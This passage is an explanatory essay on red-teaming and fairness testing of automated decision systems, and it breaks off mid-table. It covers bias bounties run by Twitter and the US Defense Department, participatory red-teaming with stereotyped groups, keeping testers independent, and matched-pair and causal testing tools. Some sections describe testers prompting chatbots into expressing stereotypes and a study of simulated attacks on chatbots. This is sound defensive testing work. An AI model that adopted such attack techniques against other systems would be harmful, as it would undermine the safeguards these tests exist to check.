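Belonging to a particular group does not make someone good at spotting bias in general. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025) reports three experiments in which 769 people assessed a prototype that recognised emotions in faces. In one version, the happy faces in the training data were all white and the sad ones all Black. Most participants noticed no bias, according to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*. In the third experiment, which had equal numbers of Black and white participants, the Black participants were more likely to see the problem, but often only when the sad faces were Black. People of all backgrounds relied much more on the system's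 visible mistakes than on its training data. An agency should therefore recruit testers from each group that its system might treat unfairly, and show them actual decisions instead of asking them to inspect the training data.

In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) had 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology, from nine Asian countries, pose as ordinary users and look for stereotypes in four language models. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* reports that they collected 1,335 successful examples in half a day, 69.4% of them in regional languages and 30.6% in English. Without the number of attempts in each language, these shares do not show that regional-language prompts were more likely to succeed, and IMDA acknowledges that the testers' language skills affected the split.

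The preparation for that exercise is better evidence that local knowledge helps. Before testing, the specialists from each country named the biases that worried them most, and the Indian group added caste, which American lists of protected characteristics usually leave out. Even a skilled team would not have written tests for caste if it had never thought of it.

### What the bias bounties found

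A bias bounty offers the public or an invited crowd money for finding discriminatory behaviour, much as software companies pay for reports of security flaws. Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, found only five programmes, all run by American organisations and started between 2021 and 2024.

Twitter ran the first algorithmic bias bounty contest in August 2021. Its software cropped photographs for previews by predicting which part people would look at first, and users had complained that it favoured white faces. The company's own study confirmed that the software treated people unequally. Twitter then gave entrants the model, its code and a week to work, and offered $7,000 in prizes.

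The winning entry in Twitter's bias bounty challenge altered faces and showed that the model preferred slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned ones. Other entrants found that the model rarely picked out people with white hair in group photographs, and that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* acknowledges that entrants identified harms to groups its earlier work had not addressed, including veterans, religious groups and people with disabilities. This is decent evidence that outsiders find additional harms, although these entrants had Twitter's published study to build on.

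Critics thought Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty was too safe. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* points out that Twitter opened a relatively unimportant algorithm and kept the ones that rank posts and target advertisements closed. The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected to the scoring, which gave entrants more points for harms that affected more people and so discouraged them from looking for harms to small groups such as trans people.

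The US Defense Department followed in January 2024 with a bounty for finding bias in an open-source chatbot with prompts that the military might plausibly write. It offered $24,000 and required no coding experience. The first 35 people to produce five valid findings reached a final round. The winner, security professional Keith Hoodlet, describes the contest in SecuringDev's *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*. The chatbot discriminated against pregnant women, tended to assume that senior officers were men, and regularly preferred companies whose chief executives were men with traditionally Anglo-Saxon names. In one test it picked the same three people out of five, ten times in a row. This repetition shows only that the preference was stable. Showing that it depended on sex or ethnicity requires matched pairs, and Hoodlet eventually settled on a similar method.

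Hoodlet submitted 150 findings and found the process frustrating. The organisers dismissed some because the chatbot had hedged with words like "might" or "likely". They rejected others because the client did not consider them biased, and gave no reasons. When Hoodlet asked them to correct the priority of about a dozen accepted findings, they ruled those out too. This is one participant's account, but Hoodlet won first prize and so had less reason than most to exaggerate how unfair the judging was.

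The department had planned two bounties, according to MilitarySpot's *CDAO Launches First DoD AI Bias Bounty* (2024), but Kucenko and colleagues could find nothing about the second. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare’* (2025) describes a later exercise in which more than 200 participants, including clinicians and health-care analysts, tested three language models for use in military medicine and reported over 800 possible flaws and biases. The department released few details, so readers can infer little from the total about how serious the flaws were or whether other testers would have missed them.

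Opening a contest to the public does not ensure a broad range of participants. Kucenko and colleagues note that four of the five programmes admitted the public, yet the known winners came mainly from quantitative fields, often AI. This narrow range of backgrounds may matter less for a system that scores records. In one trial they describe, 83 students in 36 teams looked for subgroups for which a model made poor predictions and proposed better models for those subgroups. Combining human analysis of the data with automated search worked better than automated search alone.

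### The dispute over involving affected people

Supporters of participation argue that people who have lived with a form of discrimination recognise it where experts see nothing wrong. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) cites work in which community evaluation revealed culturally specific harms that standard methods had missed. In the most detailed recent study, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), Kim, Lim and colleagues recruited 20 South Koreans who had attended universities outside Seoul. Many employers and acquaintances regard graduates of these universities as inferior. Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to express that prejudice.

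The participants made 82 attempts and rated 52 successful. They built scenarios from their own lives. One had worked as a private tutor, had heard that parents in a competitive neighbourhood wanted only graduates of prestigious universities, and used that in a test. Participants also objected to answers that treated discrimination as a fact of life for the individual to overcome, which an outsider might have accepted as sensible advice.

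But the study had no outsiders for comparison, and the participants graded their own attempts. *Queering the Audits* (2026) also lacks a comparison. It reports an audit by 16 people at a queer-focused workshop, all with technical backgrounds in AI, but no technical audit to compare it with. Together with the *STAR* results, these studies leave it plausible but unproven that affected people find more failures, though there is better evidence that they judge failures differently.

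The first objection is that the work can distress the people who do it. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants' distress and negative emotions rose sharply during the task, and afterwards they thought others saw their group less favourably than they had believed before. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One described a pounding heartbeat. This happened despite several precautions. The researchers had excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, staff trained in counselling watched the sessions, and anyone could stop at any time on full pay.

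But the participants also reported a greater sense of agency, and 14 wanted more time. Their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Screening out vulnerable people protects them but weakens the test, since the people whom discrimination has hurt most may know most about it. Testing a scoring system should be less upsetting than provoking insults, although asking somebody to recall a false accusation of fraud could be worse.

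Organisers can reduce the harm but not remove it. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends having psychological safeguards in place before anyone enrols, and Ahmad and colleagues add informed consent and fair pay. Pay also addresses part of the complaint about free labour, which critics raised about Twitter's bounty because the company kept ideas from many entrants who received nothing. Kim and colleagues paid $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or roughly $15 to $19 an hour. An agency that pays claimants should first make sure the fee does not reduce their benefits.

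Token participation is harder to fix with money. Kucenko and colleagues summarise a workshop on queer perspectives, which concluded that bounties cannot be effective unless the communities own them. Participants complained that bounties invite people to improve a system but not to ask whether it should exist. Kucenko and colleagues acknowledge that organisations might see even joint design as an extra burden, but recommend case studies of it to find ways of reconciling the two sides' interests.

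A public agency has less excuse than a company for not designing the tests with the people affected. It can let them add harms to the plan, help set the pass marks, and recommend cancelling the project, as Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients and their advocates could when the city developed its welfare model. The people who will bear the system's errors have a claim to be heard on the choice of measures, even if they find no more faults than other testers would.

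### Keeping the testers independent

Whether an external tester is independent depends largely on who controls the scope of the test. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods. It then ran 22,500 simulated attacks on chatbots to isolate the effect of the instructions, and found that they affected how often the attacks succeeded. An AI system carried out the attacks, so people might respond differently. But the paper's broader point applies to human testers too: instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal, and its results are hard to interpret without knowing the instructions.

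Organisations that set the scope of testing themselves tend to make it narrow. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) finds that current practice favours risks that are easy to measure, matter for compliance or have already caused public controversy. Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024) reports that the Defense Department's bounty covered bias in the legal sense, meaning a disproportionate effect on a protected class. A tester who found that the chatbot disfavoured people without a fixed address might not have qualified for a bounty. The organisers also changed some rules before the final round. It would be better to let testers add harms to the plan and require the organisation to give written reasons for refusing one. The organisation should also publish the testers' instructions with the results.

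The testers should also keep their cases secret from the developers until the test. A developer who has seen the cases can fix those and leave the underlying fault, perhaps without meaning to. It can also be useful to hide information from the testers. The organisers of the military medicine exercise hid the names of the three models so that their reputations would not bias the testers' judgement.

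Payment can bias testers toward reporting too much or too little. A bounty hunter earns more by reporting more, and Kucenko and colleagues note that very large prizes can attract more false reports. An auditor who hopes for repeat business, or a bounty platform whose customers are the companies under test, has a reason to report less. A fixed fee, due whatever the testers find, removes the incentive to over-report but only weakens the incentive to under-report, so somebody other than the project's manager should choose the auditor and approve the payment.

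Finally, testers need the right to publish their findings. Twitter let entrants publish theirs after a set period without asking permission. Organisations have legitimate reasons for caution, including personal data and trade secrets, but a fixed delay and the power to remove specific details can address most of them. A veto would let the organisation publish only the favourable audits. The parties should agree on publication terms before work starts, especially where the company under test is also the client, as in the audit of the hiring tool pymetrics.

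### A team for a mid-sized public agency

Suppose a city agency with a few hundred staff wants to test a system that picks welfare claims for investigation. It could manage with ten people, most of them part-time:

- A test lead from the agency's audit or legal office, who keeps the dated plan. The lead reports to the head of the agency, because the project's manager has a launch date to protect.
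- One developer, who explains the inputs and runs the cases. Nobody else can do this as quickly, but the developer should neither choose the cases nor grade them.
- An outside specialist in discrimination testing, on a fixed fee and with a right to publish. The specialist designs the comparisons and checks whether a gap could be due to chance.
- Two caseworkers from different offices, who know how records go wrong and what a flag sets in motion. With only one, the team might mistake a local habit for a general rule.
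- Five current or former claimants from the groups that the system is most likely to wrong. They write cases, add harms to the plan and help to grade results. The agency needs several because people may notice bias mainly against their own group, and because a single claimant would struggle to contradict a room of professionals.

Three people who did not write a case should grade it, and at least one of them should be a claimant. If they disagree, the lead should record each verdict and its reasons rather than average them, because the disagreement may reflect the graders' backgrounds. A counsellor should be on call throughout.

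The agency should probably not run a public bounty before release. The agency would need a version of the system that revealed nobody's records, and staff to check the reports; one contestant in the Defense Department's bounty sent 150. The winners would probably be technically trained people, and the outside specialist already supplies those skills.

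## How to build the test inputs

After a red team has written down the harms it will test for and the pass marks, it needs test records. Most of the design work goes into cases that a random sample of recent applications or claims would rarely include. Testers usually start with matched pairs.

### Matched pairs

To build a pair, the tester copies a record and changes only one trait in the copy. She runs both records through the whole system, including the threshold, and checks that the decisions match. Chen and colleagues call this kind of expected link between two outputs a metamorphic relation. Medical red teams vary patient descriptions in much the same way. The tester should also run the original record twice, because a system that gives different answers to identical inputs will produce false alarms.

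Suppose a tester gives a lending model 1,000 pairs that differ only in sex, having filled in every other field at random from its permitted values. The decision changes in 38 pairs, or 3.8%. The margin of error at 95% confidence is:

1.96 × √(0.038 × 0.962 / 1,000) ≈ 0.012

The interval therefore runs from about 2.6% to 5.0%. Narrowing it to half a percentage point either side would take about 5,600 pairs.

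In each of the 38 changes, the model gave different answers to a man and a woman with identical finances, which anybody can confirm without statistics by rerunning the pair. The interval applies to all the records that this procedure could have generated, but not to real applicants, whose finances are not random. Suppose that all 38 changes fall among the 100 records with incomes between $30,000 and $40,000. If 40% of the lender's real applicants earn that much, and they otherwise resemble the generated ones, sex could change the decision for about 15% of all applicants. If only 2% do, the figure is below 1%.

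The rate also doesn't measure which sex the model favours. If the model favoured the man in 30 pairs and the woman in 8, the approval rate would be 2.2 percentage points higher for the male versions. If it favoured each in 19 pairs, the approval rates would be equal, although the model would still be using sex to decide 38 cases.

If the tester had drawn her records at random from last year's applications, the interval would apply to last year's applicants. It still wouldn't account for people who never applied, or for discrimination that works through fields other than sex.

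### How Themis automates the test

Galhotra and colleagues built an open-source tool, Themis, that generates such tests automatically. The user supplies the software, a list of the permitted values for each field, a confidence level and an acceptable margin of error. Themis then estimates two scores:

- The group discrimination score is the highest share of favourable decisions in any group minus the lowest. If a lender approves 65% of one racial group and 23% of another, the score is 42%.
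- The causal discrimination score is the share of records for which changing the chosen traits, and nothing else, changes the decision.

By default, both scores cover every possible record. If the user instead supplies a set of records typical of real customers, the scores cover only that set, and Galhotra and colleagues call the result apparent discrimination.

To estimate the causal score, Themis works as follows:

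1. It fills in every field of a new record at random and runs the software on it.
2. It runs every version of the record that differs only in the traits under test, and stops as soon as one gets a different decision.
3. After a minimum number of records, it calculates the share p with a changed decision and the margin of error, z × √(p(1 − p)/r), where r is the number of records so far and z depends on the confidence level.
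4. If the margin is small enough, it stops. Otherwise it draws another record.

For the group score, it fixes the trait at each value in turn, fills in the rest at random and counts the favourable decisions. It stores every result, so it never runs the same record twice.

The stopping rule can end a test too early when discrimination is rare. If no decision has changed by the time Themis reaches the minimum number of records, p is zero, the formula gives a margin of zero, and the tool stops. A user who sees a score of zero should check how many records Themis tested.

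Themis can also search for every set of traits on which the software discriminates by more than a chosen limit. The number of sets doubles with each extra trait, so testing them all soon becomes impractical. Galhotra and colleagues prove that adding traits to a set never lowers its score. For example, if changing race can alter the decision for 30% of records, then changing race, age or both can alter it for at least 30%. Once a set exceeds the limit, Themis can therefore skip every larger set that contains it. In their experiments, this cut the number of tests for the causal score by a factor of 148 on average, though a few extreme cases inflate that figure. The geometric mean, which is closer to a typical case, was 26.

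Galhotra and colleagues ran Themis on 20 trained models. Some predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000, and others predicted whether German bank customers were good credit risks. Twelve of the models used methods that other researchers had designed to avoid discrimination. One of these, a decision tree trained not to discriminate by gender, had a group score of 0.52% for gender but a causal score of 11.27%. Changing a record's gender changed the decision for about one record in nine, but changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out in the group score. The same tree had a causal score of 38.4% for race, which it had not been trained to ignore. The models built without attention to fairness mostly discriminated less than those built to be fair.

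The highest scores are harder to interpret. One ordinary model scored 98.1% for country and race together, but a record counts towards that score if any of the many possible combinations of the two changes the decision. The tree's score rose from 11.2% for gender alone to 77.2% for gender, marital status and race together. Galhotra and colleagues suggest that software can look fair overall while discriminating severely within subgroups. That can happen, but a score for three traits must be at least as high as the score for any one of them, and marital status and race each scored about 36% alone.

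### Searching near a failure

Random sampling wastes most of its runs when few records reveal discrimination. Aequitas, a 2018 tool described in Chen and colleagues' survey, was the first to look for more cases near those it had already found. Ma, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances*, set out the procedure that it shares with many later tools:

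1. Choose some starting records, called seeds, either at random or from different clusters of the data.
2. Search widely from the seeds for records whose decision changes with the protected trait alone.
3. Make small changes to the other fields of each such record, for example a slightly higher income, and test every new version as a matched pair.

The last step relies on models usually treating similar inputs alike. If a model discriminates against one applicant, it will probably discriminate against others with nearly the same finances.

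The tools differ mainly in how they choose the changes. Aequitas makes them at random. ADF, the method in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021), uses a neural network's gradients, which show how much a small change in each field would move the output. This requires access to the network's internals. If the vendor keeps those secret, a tester can use ExpGA, from *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (2022), which estimates which records are most sensitive to small changes, then repeatedly alters the most promising ones. Ma and colleagues instead improve the seeds, the records from which a search starts. They train a second model on data with the protected trait altered, and choose as seeds the records on which the two models disagree. With these seeds, four existing tools found an average of 3,038 discriminatory cases,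 up from 1,803.

*Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) estimates a causal graph, a diagram of which fields influence which others, and uses it to pick the field most closely tied to the protected trait, such as marital status for age. The paper's tool, CausalFT, lets the two records in a pair differ in both fields during the search, then tries to match each record with one that differs only in the protected trait. In 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons, adding CausalFT to six existing tools increased the discrimination they found. The causal graph only guides the search, and the final pairs differ in the protected trait alone, so CausalFT does not test for proxies.

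HyFair, which Akash, Kumar and colleagues describe in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025), starts with a mathematical solver that either proves no discriminatory pair exists or finds one. If it finds one, a random search then explores similar inputs. The proof is useful because, as *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (2022) explains, testing can find counterexamples to fairness but cannot establish it. But the proof covers only pairs that differ in nothing but protected traits, and solvers struggle with more complex definitions of discrimination.

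HyFair also ranks cases by severity. For each record, it tries every combination of protected traits and counts the clearly different scores that result. On one census model with 90 combinations, the worst records produced 19 different scores. On average, only about four of the 2,245 discriminatory cases were that severe. Those four are a good place to start for a red team with a week to read results.

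Searching near known failures also inflates the number of failures reported. A tool that finds one failing record and tests a thousand near-copies may report a thousand failures that all come from one fault, and that fault may affect only a kind of applicant who appears twice a year.

The published tools are also hard to use. *Bita* (2025) reports broken software dependencies, thin documentation and a heavy reliance on benchmark datasets, and Du and Chen left some tools out of their comparison because the code would not run. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* found that companies rarely use these tools. *FairLint-DL* (2026) runs the tests inside the programmer's code editor to make them easier to use. Much of the evidence for these tools comes from the same few public datasets, especially the census one, so their success rates may not carry over to a welfare office's records. An agency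 with one developer could reasonably write its own script for matched pairs and use a search tool only if the pairs reveal a problem.

### Proxies

All of these methods, from hand-made pairs to HyFair, can miss proxies, such as the savings that stood in for age in the earlier lending example. If an organisation deletes the protected field, every pair will pass even though the proxies remain. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes deleting the field, an approach known as fairness through unawareness.

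A tester can change the related fields as well. *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on a small hiring program. The program uses only an applicant's years of experience and college rank, where a lower number is better. It hires anybody from a college ranked 5 or better, and anybody else whose experience minus college rank is above −5. In the simulated population, belonging to one ethnic group adds 5 to an applicant's college rank. An applicant outside that group with 13 years of experience and a college ranked 16 scores −3 and is hired. The same person in that group would have attended a college ranked 21, scored −8 and been rejected.

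Changing only ethnicity would never alter a decision, because the program has no ethnicity field. When Akash and colleagues changed college rank too, the decision changed for 2,250 of 30,000 applicants, or 7.5%. Their tool, Remi, then learned rules describing these applicants, such as a college ranked between about 15 and 17 combined with 12 to 15 years of experience. An employer could limit the harm without retraining the model by sending cases that match such rules to a human reviewer, provided the reviewer decides better than the program.

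In that example the researchers knew that ethnicity moved the rank by exactly 5, because they had written the simulation. A real tester has to estimate the effect, usually from the same records that trained the model. *TabChange* (Dahal and Kacker, 2026) points out that software which infers causal graphs makes mistakes, and that experts have to check the results.

An easier proxy test requires no causal model. The tester trains a simple model to predict the protected trait from the other inputs, then tests it on records not used in training. If 60% of applicants are men, 62% accuracy in predicting sex means the inputs contain little information about it, while 90% means they contain a lot. The tester can then check which fields the predictions depend on, remove or blur them, retrain the lending model, and see whether the gap between groups shrinks. High accuracy shows only that the lending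 model could infer an applicant's sex, not that it does.

The same test can check whether a repair has worked. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) tried a standard technique that removes each field's correlation with the protected trait. Afterwards the model could still predict the trait with 100% accuracy, apparently because the adjustment itself revealed the trait. Adjusting only the training data reduced the leak.

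These tests only work if somebody has recorded the trait. Welfare offices and employers often have no data on ethnicity or disability, or hold it separately from the decisions. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) describes a way to combine an organisation's own records with outside data and calculate which combinations of trait and decision are consistent with both. The result may be a range instead of a single figure, but even a wide range can show that a system treats groups unequally.

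### People who could not exist

The second main objection is that many generated records describe people who could not exist. Xiao, Liu and colleagues complain in *Latent Imitator* (2023) that earlier tools might approve a loan for a 10-year-old. Matched pairs can create the same problem. For example, changing only the sex in a husband's record produces a female "husband".

Yu, Carreon and colleagues (2024), in *FairLay-ML*, measured how often a test that changes only sex gives the wrong result. They drew 100 pairs at random from tests of a census model, changed only sex, then adjusted related fields by hand and checked the predictions again. The sex-only test had a false positive rate of 20.4% and a false negative rate of 27.5%. In one false positive, changing a husband's sex lowered the predicted income, but also changing "husband" to "wife" restored it.

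Those percentages are consistent with 10 false alarms among 49 harmless pairs and 14 misses among 51 discriminatory ones. If so, the simple test would have reported 47 discriminatory pairs when the adjusted test found 51. The total would have been about right even though 24 of the 100 individual verdicts were wrong. The simple test might therefore help a tester estimate the rate of discrimination, but not identify which applicants the system wrongs. This is one small sample, however, and the researchers themselves judged which adjustments were realistic.

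The simplest remedy is a list of constraints on the test inputs. *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) gives the example of a rule that nobody below a certain age is married. Caseworkers can quickly supply many such rules, but they will miss some, and some of their rules will exclude real people. Du and Chen impose no constraints on the protected trait itself, because those can be discriminatory too. For example, a rule that graduates must be over 20 would remove an unusually gifted student from the tests. Their tool instead tries to ensure that at least one record in every pair comes from the original data.

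Other tools learn from data what a plausible person looks like. Xiao and colleagues use a generative model to produce new records that resemble the old ones, and search for cases near the boundary between approval and refusal. By their measure, the results were about 20% more natural than those of earlier tools. TabChange starts from an existing record and measures how strongly the protected trait is related to the other fields. If the link is weak, it changes only the trait. Otherwise, a neural network removes the trait from the record and rebuilds the record with the new value, changing other fields only as far as necessary. In 8 of 11 tests that changed one trait, TabChange produced a higher share of realistic, minimally changed records than the tools it was compared with.

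Models trained on old data also learn patterns shaped by past discrimination. If women in the data earn less than men in the same job, a tool that generates a realistic female counterpart for a male applicant may give her a lower salary. If the lender then rejects her, the tester has to decide whether the lower income is a legitimate reason for refusal or part of the discrimination being tested for. No algorithm can settle that, because it depends on which consequences of sex a lender may take into account. When Yu and colleagues asked 17 students to construct female counterparts for a male record, the students disagreed about much simpler matters, such as whether a separated person could still be a "husband" or "wife".

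Realistic inputs can also miss problems, because a generator trained on past customers will rarely produce the unusual applicants a red team most wants to try. An impossible record can still prove that a model uses a protected trait, so the team should keep such records as evidence of how the model works but leave them out of any estimate of how many people it harms.

### Small and overlapping groups

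The overlap between two groups can be very small. If 5% of 10,000 claimants are disabled and 4% are single fathers, and the two traits are unrelated, only about 20 claimants are both. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about two of them.

The tester can look for failures with combinatorial testing, which Chen and colleagues list among the established methods. Five fields with four values each have 1,024 possible combinations, but 16 well-chosen records include every pair of values from any two fields at least once. The tester then changes the protected traits in each record and checks whether the decision changes.

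To estimate error rates, she needs real members of the group, so she should include all 20 disabled single fathers instead of a random share, and add those from earlier years if the rules were the same. Software can suggest which groups to examine. FairVis, one of two tools from the survey that are useful here, clusters similar people in the training data and ranks the clusters by how badly the model treats them. But if she checks 200 groups at the usual 5% significance level, about ten will look bad by chance even if the system is fair, so she should retest the suspicious ones on new records. The other tool, TestSGD, enlarges its samples by slightly altering real records. Altering twenty people's records fifty times each adds no new people, so the results can look more precise than they are.

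### Missing and wrong data

The tester asks caseworkers which faults they see most often in records, such as a missing address or payslips that do not match the tax record. She then introduces each fault into complete records from every group and counts how many decisions change. The damaged records should pass through the same software that prepares live data, because replacing a missing income with zero has very different effects from replacing it with the average.

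Chen and colleagues describe a speech recognition test with this design. The testers applied eight common distortions, such as noise, to recordings of different groups and compared how much each group's error rate rose.

For records, the team also needs to know how often each fault occurs. Suppose that deleting the previous address changes the decision for 4% of group A and 11% of group B, and that the address is missing for 2% of group A and 10% of group B. Out of 10,000 people in each group, the fault would change the decision for about 8 in group A and 110 in group B. That is almost 14 times as many people in group B, compared with nearly three times as many if the team counted only the decisions changed by deletion in the test.

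### Deliberately skewed training data

A tester who can retrain the model can also check how it responds to misleading training data. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (2026) does this with TabPFN, a model pre-trained for tabular data. The researchers add an artificial field that closely tracks the right answer in the training data, then reverse the relationship in the test data. A model that relied on this field will lose accuracy on the test data and may become less fair. The researchers also count how many predictions stay the same.

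The team can also use skewed data to check whether the ethical tests detect bias. It might take 20% of the people in one group who repaid their loans, relabel them as defaulters, and retrain the model. If the resulting model passes every ethical test, the tests are too weak to rely on. In a related test, the auditors of the hiring tool pymetrics tried to get a biased model past the tool's checks.

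A third use is to check individual decisions. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) examines whether changing selected training labels would alter the outcome for one person. Retraining for every possible change would take too long, so the method uses approximations to rank the labels most likely to matter. If a claimant's flag depends on a few training labels based on fraud findings that a court later overturned, she has a strong case for review.

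All of this requires access to the training process, which the buyer of a commercial product rarely has. The buyer can ask the vendor to run the tests under supervision, and should treat a refusal as a gap in the evidence.

### Changes in the population over time

The most direct way to check whether a system trained on past claimants will work on future ones is to train it on older records and test it on the latest ones, with separate error rates for each group and quarter. If performance has worsened over the past year, it will probably keep worsening after release. However, the newest cases often lack a confirmed outcome because a fraud investigation can take months.

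The tester can also change the mix of people. In the invented fraud example from the start, group A had 150 people and group B had 50, and the overall false positive rate was 20%. If each group had 100 people and nothing else changed, the system would flag 68 people instead of 60, and the overall false positive rate would rise to about 27%. An office with enough investigators for only 60 cases would have to raise its threshold, which would change all the rates.

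Reweighting old records like this assumes that the new members of a group resemble the existing ones, and that a record still means what it used to. A new benefit rule or a factory closure can break both assumptions. If hundreds of people lose their jobs in the same month, a model trained on few such cases may classify their sudden drop in income as concealment. Testers have to write these cases by hand, and claimants who have lived through a mass layoff can tell them what the records would look like.

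## Running the two kinds of test together

With the pass marks, testers and test records ready, an organisation has to decide the order in which to run the tests. For the welfare office, a sensible order has seven steps:

1. Freeze a version. The office saves the trained model, the decision threshold, the code that prepares the records and the caseworkers' instructions under one version number. If the vendor updates any of these halfway through, the functional results will describe one system and the ethical results another.
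2. Run the functional tests.
3. Run the ethical red team on the same version.
4. Repair whatever failed, and save the result as a new version.
5. Repeat both kinds of test on the new version, until one version passes everything or the team uses up the attempts that the plan allows.
6. Do a shadow run, in which the system scores live claims but nobody acts on the scores.
7. Run a pilot, in which the scores affect a limited number of real claimants.

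Amsterdam, for example, took its welfare screening model through both a shadow run and a pilot.

Each step is more realistic than the one before. A shadow run can reveal problems that don't appear in old records, such as wage data reaching the office three days late. But it can't show how caseworkers respond to a score. And if the system flags a claim that the current method would pass, nobody investigates, so nobody learns whether the flag was right. The office could investigate a random sample of all claims, although that would burden honest people too.

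### When the red team should start

Functional tests come first in this list because they are cheaper than red-teaming, which takes up the time of caseworkers, claimants and a paid specialist. If the red team tests a version that proves too inaccurate, the developers will replace it, and many of the findings will no longer apply. The red team may also spend its week reporting the same simple bug. For example, a system that misreads dates will make strange decisions about everybody.

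Majumdar and colleagues think that a red team that waits for a finished product misses the purpose of red-teaming. They divide a system's life into seven stages (inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement) and describe work for the red team in each. At inception, the team asks whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never be allowed to do. At design, it considers how people might game the system or rely on it too much, and whether the plans include monitoring from the start. During maintenance, it checks whether anybody would notice a bias that grew slowly. Retirement also has risks, because old records remain in backups and people can lose a service while the office changes systems.

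The health-care algorithm of 2019 is a good reason to start testing early. Its developers chose cost as the prediction target before they trained anything. A doctor who read the design at that stage could have asked which patients cost less than their illness would suggest, and the developers could have corrected the problem by changing a paragraph of the design.

Dividing the work resolves most of the disagreement. Red-teamers can start criticising the purpose, the target and the procedure at the design stage, because they need only documents and people to interview. Trying out difficult cases requires a working system and can wait until after the functional tests. A script that checks matched pairs takes very little effort to run, so developers can use it on every build. People who have advised on a design for months may grow attached to it, so the office should bring in some new testers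 for the later round. It is unclear how much an early start helps, because Majumdar and colleagues argue from military and security practice and don't compare projects that started red-teaming early with those that started late.

They also recommend pairing red-teaming with ordinary testing. Following CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, they treat red-teaming as one part of a larger programme of testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use. They want the programme to cover long-term effects, such as changes in how users behave, as well as immediate ones such as accuracy and bias.

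### Why every repair needs both tests again

Suppose the welfare office sets two limits. The system may misclassify at most 15% of claims, and changing a protected characteristic may alter the decision in at most 2% of matched pairs. The office tests three versions:

| Version | Error rate (limit 15%) | Changed pairs (limit 2%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 6% | Fails the ethical test |
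| 2 | 16% | 1.5% | Fails the functional test |
| 3 | 14% | 1.8% | Passes both |

After version 1 fails, the developers retrain the model with a penalty for treating the two records in a pair differently. This corrects the difference in treatment but makes the model less accurate. For version 3, they add an input for whether the employer has confirmed the claimant's wages. This recovers some of the lost accuracy and slightly raises the share of changed pairs.

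An office that repeated only the failed test would have released version 2. Its files would have contained a pass on each test, but from different versions. Even if the office had caught the accuracy problem, it might have released version 3 without rerunning the pairs. That would have turned out well only by luck, because the new input could just as easily have pushed the figure above 2%.

The ISO/IEC specification *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) warns that treating one risk can cause or increase another. Majumdar and colleagues likewise want organisations to check that fixes introduce no new problems, and they call red-teaming without this feedback loop "performative".

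The human red team should return as well, because the script finds only the kind of fault it was written to find. A caseworker might notice that the wage-confirmation input penalises people whose employers never answer letters. The office should keep every case that has exposed a fault and rerun it on later versions, in case the fault comes back. It should calculate the rates in the table from fresh cases, drawn the same way each time.

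Version 3's margins are also narrow. With 1,000 pairs, a result of 1.8% is compatible with a true rate from about 1.0% to 2.6%. The office would need roughly 17,000 pairs to bring the top of that range down to 2%, and a script can generate them. To do the same for the error rate, it would need about 4,600 claims with known outcomes, which are much harder to get.

### RISED, a combined set of tests

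Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *RISED*, offer a free software package that runs functional and ethical checks together. They designed it for systems that advise doctors. The name comes from the initials of its five dimensions:

| Dimension | Main measure | Default limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Average share of decisions that flip when the same patient's data are recorded differently | Below 5% |
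| Inclusivity | Gap in AUC between the best-served and worst-served groups | At most 0.05 |
| Sensitivity | Largest share of decisions that flip as the threshold moves between 0.1 and 0.9 | At most 10% |
| Equity | Correlation between patients' ranking by score and by medical need | At least 0.7, advisory only |
| Deployability | Time taken to score all the patients | At most half a second |

AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the condition than to a random patient who doesn't. A perfect model reaches 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

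The package calculates a 95% confidence interval for most of these measures. A model passes if the whole interval lies within the limit and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive", as it would be for version 3 on its 1,000 pairs. The rule also corrects for the higher chance of a false alarm when a team runs eight checks at once, including secondary ones such as whether predicted probabilities are about right within each group.

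An equity result can't block a release because it depends on how the tester measures need. A good measure, such as a nurse's rating of how urgent a case is, must be independent of both the model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. None of the datasets had one. On the hospital diabetes data, the correlation was 0.149 when the tester measured need by the predicted outcome and 0.762 when the tester used the number of hospital stays, which was already an input to the model.

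Bellibatlu and colleagues trained models on one invented set of patients and six real datasets, three of which come from two national health surveys, NHIS and NHANES, and one from a telephone survey, BRFSS:

| Dataset | Records | AUC | Reliability | Inclusivity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented patients | 10,000 | 0.961 | 6.4%, fail | 0.059, inconclusive | 19.9%, fail |
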